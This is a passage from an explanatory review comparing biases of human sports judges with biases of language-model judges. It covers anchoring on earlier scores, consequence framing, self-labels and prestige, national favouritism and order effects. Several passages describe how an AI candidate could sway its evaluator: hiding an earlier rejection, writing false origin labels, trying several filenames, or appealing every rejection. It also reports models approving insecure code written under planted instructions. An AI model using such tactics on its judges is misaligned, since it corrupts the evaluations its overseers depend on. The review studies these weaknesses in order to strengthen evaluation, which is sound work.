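Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the earlier verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.3-70B's barely changed. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

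On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This suggests that the judge responded more to being told of an earlier rejection than to the number itself. But this was a single task, and the added text also included an attempt number and described the work as a revision, so the result can't establish this.

An AI system that resubmits rejected work therefore has reason to hide the earlier rejection. The experiment doesn't show whether quoting a good score could help, because every earlier score was below the pass mark.

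The researchers also studied real data from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow its rules. People had labelled 441 messages, and an older model had misclassified about half of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the older model's errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when it saw the earlier, wrong label, so the label prevented nearly half of the corrections. For messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 then switched to the wrong label on about 10% of the messages it had judged correctly without one.

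A warning to disregard earlier results eliminated the average loss of accuracy on the messages whose labels the researchers had falsified, but it didn't help on a summarisation task scored from 0 to 5. There, the old score lowered GPT-4.1's new score by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking the judge to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving out the old score is more dependable whenever the judge doesn't need it.

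Human judges also adjust to one another's scores. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) describes open feedback, a system that has been used in some sports, in which judges see their colleagues' scores after each performance and before they rate the next one. Judges can't change a score they have already given, but one who has just marked higher than everyone else may be stricter with the next athlete.

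In a women's gymnastics experiment, researchers divided 23 certified Flemish judges into small panels and showed them 30 recorded vaults. Over the first 15 vaults, scores varied less within panels that received feedback on their colleagues' scores than within panels that did not. The agreement persisted over the next 15, even when the feedback stopped. This suggests that the judges had used their colleagues' scores to work out what a vault was worth, and had not merely wanted to avoid standing out.

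Closer agreement may be an improvement if feedback corrects a judge who is too harsh, but the experiment measured how much the scores varied, not whether they were right. A panel's average cancels out individual errors only if the judges do not all make the same ones. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a score is correct when judges copy one another. The sport's 2009 Code of Points prevents judges from seeing each other's scores, according to *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*, an analysis of judging at major competitions. Order effects, in which one athlete's performance affects the next athlete's score, are a separate question.

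### Telling the judge what a score will mean

An AI system may tell a judge that a rejection will delay a launch, or that a low score will lead its developer to retire it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information makes judges more lenient. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks and one general quality benchmark. The set included clearly safe responses, subtly harmful ones, openly harmful ones and refusals.

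Three models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each response was safe. They did this once with neutral instructions and three more times, each with a different statement about consequences added. According to one statement, models with low scores would be retrained, and according to another, they would be permanently withdrawn. According to the third, models with high scores would reach millions of users.

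The largest effect the researchers highlight was in DeepSeek-R1's judgments of subtly harmful responses. It marked 33.1% of them as unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wider deployment. The researchers had expected the deployment instructions to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would then do more damage.

Most effects were much smaller. The paper reports an average reduction in unsafe verdicts of about 3 percentage points, but its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average about 1.6 points. The share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, rose in 16 and did not change in 10. On the general-quality benchmark, all three judges became more likely to mark refusals as unsafe.

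Some of the leniency corrected errors. On one safety benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly marked 10% of the clearly safe responses as unsafe under neutral instructions, and 7.3% when the instructions said the score had consequences.

The experiment had no version with an irrelevant statement of similar length. Threats and rewards both tended to make the judges more lenient, so the judges may have been reacting to the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", which introduced every version, or to a longer prompt. Two judges ran with settings that minimise random variation, but DeepSeek-R1 did not, so part of its 9.8-point change may be noise.

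The researchers searched the DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning for signs that the consequences had influenced it and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this bias. That may be right, but the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". A model would probably use at least one of them while discussing thousands of potentially harmful responses, so the result is worth checking by hand.

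In this experiment, the evaluator put the statement in the judge's instructions. A candidate would usually have to make the same appeal in its report or trajectory. If appeals to consequences work like the false notes from experts, they would have less effect there, but nobody has tested this.

### When a challenge corrects a mistake

An evaluator can leave out statements about consequences without losing information about the quality of the work. Refusing to hear rebuttals, however, can leave judges' mistakes uncorrected, because the candidate may be the first to notice them. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found that models gave way in 58% of cases when challenged, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. Those models were answering questions, not judging someone else's work, but the result shows that giving way is not always an error.

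The false-note experiment also produced real corrections. Brown and colleagues examined the cases in which a note happened to point to the right verdict and the judge changed its mind. In 33% of them, the note prompted a decisive check that the judge had skipped the first time. In another 38%, the judge reconsidered evidence it already had. In the remaining 29%, the judge just believed the note and was right by luck.

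Whether challenges improve accuracy overall depends on how many of the challenged verdicts are wrong. Let w be the share that are wrong, g the share of wrong verdicts that a challenge corrects, and h the share of correct verdicts that it overturns. Challenges help if

wg > (1 − w)h, or equivalently w > h / (g + h).

At the rates in the false-note experiment, w would have to exceed about 25% for Sonnet 4.6, 37% for Opus 4.7 and 41% for GPT-OSS-120B. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong about 25% of the time, so contradicting all of its verdicts left its accuracy almost unchanged. The other judges were not wrong often enough to benefit.

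Unlike in these experiments, candidates in an appeals process choose whether to appeal. If those with good grounds appeal more often, a larger share of the challenged verdicts will be wrong, and hearing the appeals is more likely to help. That selection depends on appeals having some drawback for the candidate, such as lost time or embarrassment, but an AI system can write a confident appeal against every rejection with almost no effort.

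Candidates also have no reason to appeal against mistakes in their favour. In the earlier worked example, the judge passed 32 of an agent's 40 successes and 9 of its 60 failures. Of the 59 attempts it rejected, only 8, or 14%, were successes. If the agent appeals against every rejection and the judge reverses its verdicts at Sonnet 4.6's rates, the judge will correct about 3 of the 8 wrongful rejections and wrongly pass about 5 more failures, and the 9 failures it passed the first time will stay passed.

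A judge can do better if it checks what the appeal claims, for example by looking in the database for a refund under the order number the agent gives. Rules for appeals can require claims that specific. But the judge must also act on what it finds, and Opus 4.7 often failed to do so when an expert's note contradicted the evidence.

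## Reputation and ties between judge and candidate

The notes and earlier scores in those experiments were about the work being judged. A judge may also know who did the work, and may expect it to be good because the candidate's past work was good, or favour it because judge and candidate share a country, a developer or even an identity.

### Known skaters and harder routines

Findlay and Ste-Marie (2004) studied reputation in figure skating by comparing how judges scored skaters they knew and skaters they did not. Judges who knew a skater ranked that skater higher and also gave higher marks for technical merit.

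Reputation could influence a judge first in noticing elements and errors, and later in deciding what the performance was worth. *The name game*, a University of Ottawa thesis on the same question, distinguishes these two stages and cites Plessner's 1999 finding that expectations affected both in gymnastics. The distinction matters for remedies because a replay can help a judge who missed an error but not one who saw it and excused it.

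Reputation seems to matter more when judges have more discretion. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study by Salomon and Waguespack, who ordered Olympic sports by how subjective the judging is, from track and field, where results are measured by clock or tape, to figure skating, where officials decide almost everything. They found that countries with a history of success benefited from subjective judging.

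A candidate can also create an expectation by attempting something difficult. Some gymnastics competitions score difficulty and execution separately, so a hard routine should earn nothing extra for execution. Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines received higher execution scores anyway, so their totals rewarded difficulty twice.

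Gymnasts who attempt harder routines may also execute them better, which makes it hard to separate skill from bias in the judging. Morgan and Rotthoff acknowledge this problem but consider their evidence strong. A later study, *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, found a large effect for women and none for men. If judges rewarded difficulty wherever they saw it, the effect should appear in both competitions.

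### When to trust a reputation

Using a reputation is not always a mistake. Suppose a candidate's record predicts a performance of quality m, and the candidate's actual performances vary around m with variance v. The judge sees a quality of x, which differs from the true quality by an error with variance s². If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate as

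(v·x + s²·m) / (v + s²).

The record should get more weight when the judge is less accurate (large s²) or the candidate is more consistent (small v). For example, suppose a famous skater's record predicts a score of 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The record then gets a weight of 20%, so a performance that looked like a 7 receives 7.2. For a newcomer, the judge may know only that newcomers average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. A performance that looked like a 7 would then receive about 6.9.

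These estimates are more accurate on average than those based only on what the judge observes, but they underrate anyone who performs better than expected. That may be acceptable to a developer choosing which of two agents to hire for a year, but it is harder to defend in a competition meant to reward performance on the day.

The formula also assumes that x and m are separate pieces of evidence. If the skater's name has already changed what the judge thinks they saw, x includes some of the reputation, and adding m counts it twice. In the example, a judge who has unconsciously raised the score to 7.2 and then allows for the record arrives at 7.36, which gives the record a weight of 36% instead of 20%.

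A panel can also give a candidate's record too much weight, even when every judge reasons correctly. A judge working alone would be right to give the record a weight of 20%. If nine judges each do this, their average also gives it 20%. But if their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of only 0.25/9, or about 0.03, so the record should get a weight of less than 3%. The panel would do better if the judges scored only what they saw and someone added the record once, at the end.

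Reputations can also reinforce themselves. If a famous name raises a candidate's score and that score goes into the record, later judges will treat the inflated record as new evidence. An AI system's leaderboard rank has this weakness if similar model judges produced the ranking.

### Labels on identical work

Researchers can change a model judge's belief about who did the work without changing the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also wanted to prevent judges from recognising a model's writing style, so they had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

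The researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally when they were unlabeled. They then showed the judge every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on average when the selection was labeled as the judge's own, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

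The effect was smaller when the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

A filename can also label a document's source. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three models four documents he had written and asked them to rate the writing from 0 to 10. The filenames suggested that the document came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey or Chen, or gave no source. He repeated the request 152 times for each combination of model, document and filename.

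The AI names had small effects on average. Compared with the human name Sergey or no name, they lowered scores by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised them by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges did not consistently favor their own family of models.

The effects on some individual documents were larger than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename mentioned Claude than when it mentioned a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. In a second study with 90 AI-written texts, less than a fifth of the variation that labels caused in Sonnet's scores was consistent across texts, compared with nearly two-thirds for the other two judges.

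This unpredictability makes it hard to exploit a label without testing it first, but a candidate that can submit the same document many times could try several names and keep the one that scores highest. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the file. Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed it from uploads. In a small test on the exam answer, the Claude label raised Sonnet's score when the filename was in the prompt and lowered it when Sonnet opened an uploaded file.

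### Famous universities and a null result

Human reviewers are known to favour prominent authors. Popov cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reviewers rated the same paper as more novel, relevant and clearly written when a Nobel laureate was listed as an author. Two studies from August 2026 tested whether model reviewers do the same and reached opposite conclusions.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published papers from the natural and social sciences, both as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. They varied the author's name and university, using two famous universities (Harvard and Stanford) and two less well known ones. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of papers the reviewer recommended rejecting from 6.7% to 7.2%.

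Naming an author at all had a larger effect, lowering the rejection rate by 1.7 points compared with anonymous papers. This estimate is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations were for anonymous papers. At these rates, about 40 of those 500 would be rejections.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of institutional prestige on review scores. Alharbi gave 165 conference submissions to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, without author names, with authors at highly ranked institutions, or with authors at invented institutions whose names sounded minor. Average scores out of 10 for these three conditions were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 from Qwen, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from Pixtral.

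Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers to see whether reviewers check famous authors less carefully, and found that they did not. The odds of finding an error were slightly higher with a prestigious affiliation than with none, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two studies' scores differ less than their conclusions do. In Alharbi's study, Qwen's average score was 0.8% lower for minor institutions than for prestigious ones, and Pixtral's was 0.7% lower. These drops are about the same as the penalties that Howell and colleagues report. Howell and colleagues had 40,000 responses per level of prestige for each question, while Alharbi had 990 reviews per condition for each model. A difference of less than 1% could therefore be statistically significant in the larger study and go undetected in the smaller one. Alharbi's result is good evidence against a large prestige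 effect in these two models, but not against a small one.

His reviewers also scored papers so similarly that prestige had little room to affect the results. Without figures, they gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers gave 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. His reviewers also found only 12% of the planted errors unless he told them to check. A judge that barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones may ignore affiliations for the same reason. Final scores can also hide a bias. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models that found a strong and consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. In that audit, biases that looked weak in the final scores showed up in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible score.

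The invented institutions may also matter, because an unknown name gives a model little information, whereas the model may have learned from its training data that a real university ranks low. Both studies used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence about how current judges respond to prestige.

Howell and colleagues call their effect a bias because the papers were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about quality. But the affiliation was uninformative only because the researchers assigned it at random, which the judge could not have known. A reviewer who cannot check a paper's data might reasonably give some weight to a true affiliation. Random labels are still the right test for self-advocacy, because a candidate that writes its own label can write a false one.

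### Judges and their compatriots

A judge may favour a candidate because of a tie between them. The economist Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2006 that Olympic judges in both ski jumping and figure skating gave athletes from their own countries higher scores than other judges did. Ski-jumping judges compensated for one another's national bias, while skating judges appeared to trade votes and form blocs. Biased judges were less likely to be selected for the Olympics in ski jumping, but more likely in skating.

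The issue returned at the Winter Olympics in February 2026. In ice dance, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 225.82 points to 224.39. The French judge favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, the second of two rounds. Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans in that round, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chock and Bates say their near perfect skate felt like a win* (2026).

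Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reports that the International Skating Union defended the result, expressing "full confidence in the scores given" and saying that a range of scores on a panel was normal. It pointed to the dropping of the highest and lowest marks, a technical panel that verifies the elements, and a committee that reviews the judges' work.

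Skretta (2026) reports in *ISU defends Olympic ice dance scoring after French judge's margin swings gold* that the Americans would have won without the French judge's score. That calculation still includes the free dance score from an American judge, who also had a tie to one of the leading couples.

National favouritism was common at these Games. Analysing the scores for Sportico, Akabas found that a judge from a skater's own country gave 1.93 points more than other judges in the short programmes and 3.34 more in the long ones. According to Sauertieg's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*, judges scored compatriots in 100 performances. The judge from the skater's country gave the panel's highest score in 27 of them and its lowest in two. On a panel of nine, chance alone would produce about 11 of each.

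### Taste or strategy

A judge may favour a skater from the same country without being dishonest. The two may share ideas about good skating, and the judge may know the skater's abilities better than the rest of the panel does. Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, looks for the cause of this favouritism in the shared national background.

Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, tried to separate such innocent causes from deliberate help. They collected nearly 207,000 scores from 620 judges over ten seasons and compared each judge's scores with those of the rest of the panel. Judges scored compatriots higher by 1.73% of the scale, whose maximum is roughly the best score of the season.

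In competitions that draw the starting order at random, the premium was about 1.99% for a compatriot who skated first and 1.29% for one who skated last. Liu and Shen argue that the effects of shared taste and familiarity should not depend on a random draw, so these can explain at most 1.29 percentage points of the 1.64% average premium, and at least a fifth of it must have another cause. They suggest that judges also act strategically, since a judge who has seen most of the field can better tell whether extra points could change the result and how many it would take.

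The Bayesian formula offers a less suspicious explanation. Early in a competition, a judge may be less sure of that day's standard and so rely more on what they already know about a compatriot. That reliance should fade as the judge sees more skaters. The effect of familiarity would then depend on starting position after all, and the estimate of one-fifth would be too high.

Judges' treatment of their compatriots' rivals is harder to explain innocently. In the second round, judges took 0.26% of the scale off the marks of skaters who performed soon after a skater from the judge's own country, but only if that compatriot was still in contention for a good place. A dislike of foreign styles would not explain this, because it would not depend on the compatriot's chances. Each penalty is small, but a skater may face several judges with a reason to impose one.

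Evidence for vote trading was weaker. Skaters received higher scores when another judge on the panel came from their country, but the effect on the total score halved and lost statistical significance once Liu and Shen controlled for indicators of the skater's quality, such as earlier championship results.

To see how much the choice of judges mattered in the Olympic ice dance, they simulated every panel the draw could have produced from the 13 eligible judges. The table shows how often the French couple would have led each round, allowing for ordinary disagreement among judges.

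| Judges on the panel | French couple leads the rhythm dance | French couple leads the free dance |
|---|---|---|
| French but not American | 65% | 85% |
| Both | 42% | 75% |
| Neither | 24% | 64% |
| American but not French | 12% | 49% |

The actual draw put the French judge on both panels and the American judge only on the second. In simulated panels without random disagreement, including the French judge raised the French couple's margin by an average of about 0.8 points in the rhythm dance and 0.6 in the free dance. Together these nearly equal the winning margin of 1.43 points.

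This does not show that bias decided the title. The champion changed in 45–57% of the simulation's draws, but it also changed in about a third of draws in a version with honest disagreement and no bias. The margin was so small that another fair panel could easily have chosen differently. Liu and Shen also warn against using their estimates as evidence against particular judges.

The national premium has fallen from an average of 2.43% of the scale in the first two seasons to 1.44% in the most recent five. The drops coincided with suspensions for national bias and more detailed reviews of judges' scores. The scoring rules also changed at the time of the first drop, so closer scrutiny may not explain the whole decline.

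### When a model judges its own work

The closest parallel among model judges is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. This bias is easy to overstate, because a strong model may rate its own work highly because the work is better. The table shows this problem in the story experiment. Its first column of figures compares the scores each judge gave to its own and other models' selections when the selections were unlabelled. The other two show how each label changed the judge's scores for the matched selections.

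| Judge | Own minus others, no label | Change when labelled its own | Change when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
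| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Kimi K2.6 seems to favour itself most, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for each selector's quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed considerably, so the near-zero average doesn't mean every judge was impartial. Without a label, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own selections lowest relative to others, yet its scores depended on the label more than any other judge's did.

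Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that models prefer their own work because it is familiar. But their design removed the wording, which may be what makes a text familiar to a model. Popov's three judges rated 90 complete texts without a named source. After adjusting for the judge's severity and the writer's quality, he found self-preference in two of the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own family's texts 0.34 extra points, and Gemini 4 Argon gave its own 0.55. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

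A model may also judge work more leniently because it has just produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026) by having models write code or take actions and then rate the result. The model gave its rating either in the conversation where it had done the work or in a new conversation where a user presented the same work.

In the new conversation, a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests outscored a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its work in its next turn and 89% when it did so in the same response. Ratings rose mainly for bad code. In another test, the models had followed planted instructions to write insecure code. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own earlier work.

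Some individual ratings changed drastically. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when evaluating the action afresh, but 0 after taking the action itself. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with the story experiment, where an explicit label changed scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, also a small change. The label mattered there because nothing else distinguished the selections. In the coding experiment, having done the work had a much larger effect than being told so.

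Khullar and colleagues note that ordinary tests of a judge can miss this problem. Claude Sonnet 4 separated good patches from bad 99% of the time when it rated GPT-5's code as though the code were its own earlier work. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed collection of other models' work would see this figure and might then use the judge to check the judge's own work, where it does worse.

A model could also rate its own work above better human work without any bias towards itself. If it can't recognize what makes a research report good, it may write a poor one and then fail to rate a better human one above it.

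### How far the comparison with sport goes

In both settings, a small average bias can decide a close contest. Judges also tend to have more room for bias when criteria are vague. Skating judges favoured compatriots more on composition than on skating skills, and more on step sequences than on jumps. In the story experiment, labels had about half as much effect on coherence, where a judge can look for contradictions, as on how well the ingredients enriched one another. But the coding experiment suggests this pattern is unreliable, because models were lenient towards their own patches even though tests could show whether the code worked.

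The motives are less alike. A skating judge's federation benefits when a compatriot wins a medal, and the penalties on rivals suggest that some judges act on this interest. None of the experiments on model judges shows a similar attempt to influence a ranking. The filename effects changed direction from one document to the next, so they would make a poor strategy. But a developer has an interest in the result and can choose a judge that happens to rate its model's work highly.

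An Olympic panel also has judges with different loyalties. If both leading couples have a compatriot on the panel, the biases partly offset each other. Nine verdicts from one model all reflect the same preferences. If the candidate is built on that model too, every verdict comes from a judge related to it, which may also share its blind spots.

Unlike skaters, who cannot compete under someone else's name, an AI system can often choose how to describe its origins. But a developer can give a model judge the same work under several names and measure how much the score changes, which isn't possible with an Olympic panel because the judges can't score the same performance again without knowing who skated.

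## Order of presentation

A candidate's score can also change because of its place in the sequence the judge sees, which is called a serial position effect. The influence comes from the position or from other candidates, whereas in the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the judge saw an earlier score for the same work.

### Late starts in music and skating

Bruine de Bruin found in *Save the last dance for me* (2005) that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with a song's place in the running order. They rose steadily, without dipping in the middle, even when jurors scored each song straight away. Memory does not easily explain this pattern. People recall the first and last items of a list best, so jurors might favour early and late songs, but only if they scored everything at the end. Skating judges, who score each performance immediately, also gave later skaters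 higher marks at World and European competitions.

Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form impressions one performer at a time, regardless of when they have to give the score. One way this could raise later scores is that judges compare each new performer with earlier ones, and may notice what the newcomer adds more than what the newcomer lacks. If the additions are mostly attractive, scores will drift upwards.

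Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, note that Bruine de Bruin confirmed the skating result a year later with more data. Organisers draw the first-round order at random, but in the second round the skaters with better first-round scores perform later. Late skaters in the second round would therefore score higher even if the judging were perfect. The first-round order is unrelated to skill because it is random, and skaters who drew a late start in that round scored higher in both rounds. A late first-round start can thus raise a skater's first-round score, which in turn can earn a later, more favourable start in the second round.

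### Places that signal quality

Gymnastics teams traditionally put their weakest gymnast first and their best last, and judges have come to expect this, according to Sports Illustrated's *A gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984). John Scheer, a professor at the University of Nebraska, tested the effect of order at a 1973 meet by creating two versions in which the first and fourth gymnasts swapped places. Gymnasts had a significant advantage when they appeared fourth, according to the Journal of Young Investigators' *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017).

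Plessner (1999), in *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, had 48 judges score videotaped routines from a men's team competition. The same routine appeared either first or fifth in its team's lineup. Whether its position affected the score depended on how difficult the judging task was. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, expectations affected both what judges noticed and how they valued it.

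The expectation is reasonable if coaches do save their best gymnast for last. But it penalises a good gymnast who goes first, just as a modest reputation penalises a skater who performs unusually well.

### The performance just before

Judges may also compare a candidate with the previous one. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher after a high-scoring predecessor. Psychologists call a shift towards the previous score *assimilation* and a shift away from it *contrast*. Laboratory experiments produced both effects. Judges who believed that two gymnasts came from the same country gave them more similar scores, and judges who believed that they came from different countries gave them less similar scores. The proposed explanation is that judges who start by looking for similarities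 find more of them, and likewise for differences.

In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) reports a similar result for exams. Participants graded two students after a seemingly unrelated task that directed their attention to similarities or differences. Both assimilation and contrast appeared, but assimilation was stronger. Other studies disagree about which effect to expect. According to *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, singers in the *Idol* television series did worse after a weak contestant, which suggests assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment that found contrast, in which mediocre essays scored higher after poor essays than after good ones.

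Sports results are weaker evidence than the experiments. The starting order in the 2004 Olympic data was not random, and if gymnasts of similar ability perform one after another, their scores will be correlated even if the order does not influence the judges.

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, shows how misleading correlations between consecutive scores can be. In all eight events he studied, a judge's consecutive scores were positively correlated, which looks like assimilation. But the dives got harder and scores fell from round to round, so consecutive scores tended to be similar anyway. When Kramer analysed each round separately, he found contrast instead.

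Even that result is hard to interpret, because a diving pair can't follow itself. After the best of eight pairs has dived, the next must be worse, so consecutive scores will be negatively correlated even if the judges are unbiased. For eight pairs in random order, the expected correlation is about −1/7. Each event also used the same order in every round, so it provides only one random draw of the order, however many scores the judges gave.

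### Keeping extreme marks in reserve

A further explanation is that judges are cautious with extreme marks at first. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) uses the example of a professor conducting a series of oral exams. If the first student gets an A, the professor has no higher grade left for a better student. If the first student fails, the professor must also fail everyone who does equally badly. Examiners therefore avoid extreme grades until they have calibrated their scale by learning which performances deserve which grades.

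If this account is right, going early should hurt good candidates and help bad ones. In two experiments with videotaped exams, a good performance never received an A when it came first, but received one 11.5% of the time when it came fifth. A poor performance failed 22.4% of the time when it came first and 30.6% of the time when it came fifth. Referees also gave yellow cards less often when they judged ten fouls in chronological order as a series than when they judged them individually in random order (36.4% against 47.3%).

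A rival theory is that judges compare each performance with the sample of performances they have in mind. At the start, this sample comes from long-term memory and includes the best and worst they have ever seen, so the first performance looks ordinary. Unkelbach and Memmert describe an experiment designed to separate the two theories, in which every judge rated one gymnastics performance as good, average or bad. Judges who expected to rate only that one chose "good" or "bad" 57% of the time, compared with 25% for judges who expected to rate seven more. Neither group had seen an earlier performance in the experiment, so the difference must have come from what they expected.

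If uncertainty about the scale is the cause, showing judges the range in advance should help. In *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015) had handball coaches grade 20 young players on video in random order. On a dribbling test, coaches who saw no examples beforehand gave the best or worst grade 2 times in their first 150 ratings and 8 times in the next 150. Coaches who had first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test gave 11 and 9 such grades. These numbers are small, but a gymnastics test showed the same pattern.

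Giving marks only at the end is a less certain remedy. It removed the effect in a preliminary experiment, but Eurovision jurors who scored at the end still favoured later songs. Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that judges may form provisional verdicts before the end and then adjust them too little.

### Gymnastics finals with a random order

Recent studies of elite gymnastics cast doubt on whether performing late is generally an advantage. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* examined 1,239 routines from the 2013 World Championships. Gymnasts who performed later received higher execution scores, but the association disappeared after controlling for routine difficulty. Joustra and colleagues object that similar studies used qualifying rounds, where coaches can influence the order and some gymnasts don't need to do their best.

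One study used 1,434 gymnastics routines from finals between 2009 and 2017, in which organisers had drawn the order by lot. Each later place in the order raised women's execution scores by 0.044 standard deviations, or about 0.01 to 0.03 points. For men, the estimate was 0.006 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The previous gymnast's score had no detectable effect on the next gymnast's for either sex.

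Even 0.03 points per place can matter. At the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied for third place on the balance beam, and Raisman's higher execution score won her the bronze. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last. On the average estimate, that difference in starting place is worth nearly 0.2 points, although an average can't show what decided this final.

The effect appears only for women, but the estimates for men and women are only about 1.6 standard errors apart, so the evidence that order affects women more than men is weak. Joustra and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the judges of women's events also mark artistry, which is more subjective. Another possibility is that women who perform late do better because they know what score they need.

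### When a model judge scores a batch

Developers often put many items into one prompt so that the judge reads the instructions only once. The judge writes its verdicts in order, and each verdict can depend on earlier ones.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave the same 30 research proposals to three models in 200 shuffled batches. The models accepted or rejected each proposal in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns.

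As in diving, a small gap would appear even if the verdicts were independent. A proposal that follows an accepted one comes from the other 29, which are slightly worse on average than all 30. But with 30 proposals, this can account for at most 3.4 percentage points (1/29) of the observed 6.4-point gap.

Li and Ding's statistical model allows for this by giving each proposal its own quality. In its simplest form, it is

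log-odds of acceptance = θ + βY + γF + u,

where θ is the proposal's quality, Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, F is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 for the rest, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. For Gemini, β was about −0.53. A proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 58% chance after an acceptance. This is a larger effect than the raw gap suggests, partly because acceptances cluster in lenient batches, which hides some of it. For Claude, β was about −1.06, and verdicts two and three places back also mattered.

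Being first can also affect an item's chance of acceptance. Li and Ding used Claude's coefficients to simulate batches of six equally good items. The simulated judge accepted the first item 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the others 51% to 54%. With Gemini's coefficients, the first item was accepted slightly less often than the rest.

The model also predicted new data well. In 100 further batches, 34 of the 36 statistics describing how one verdict followed another fell within its 95% prediction intervals.

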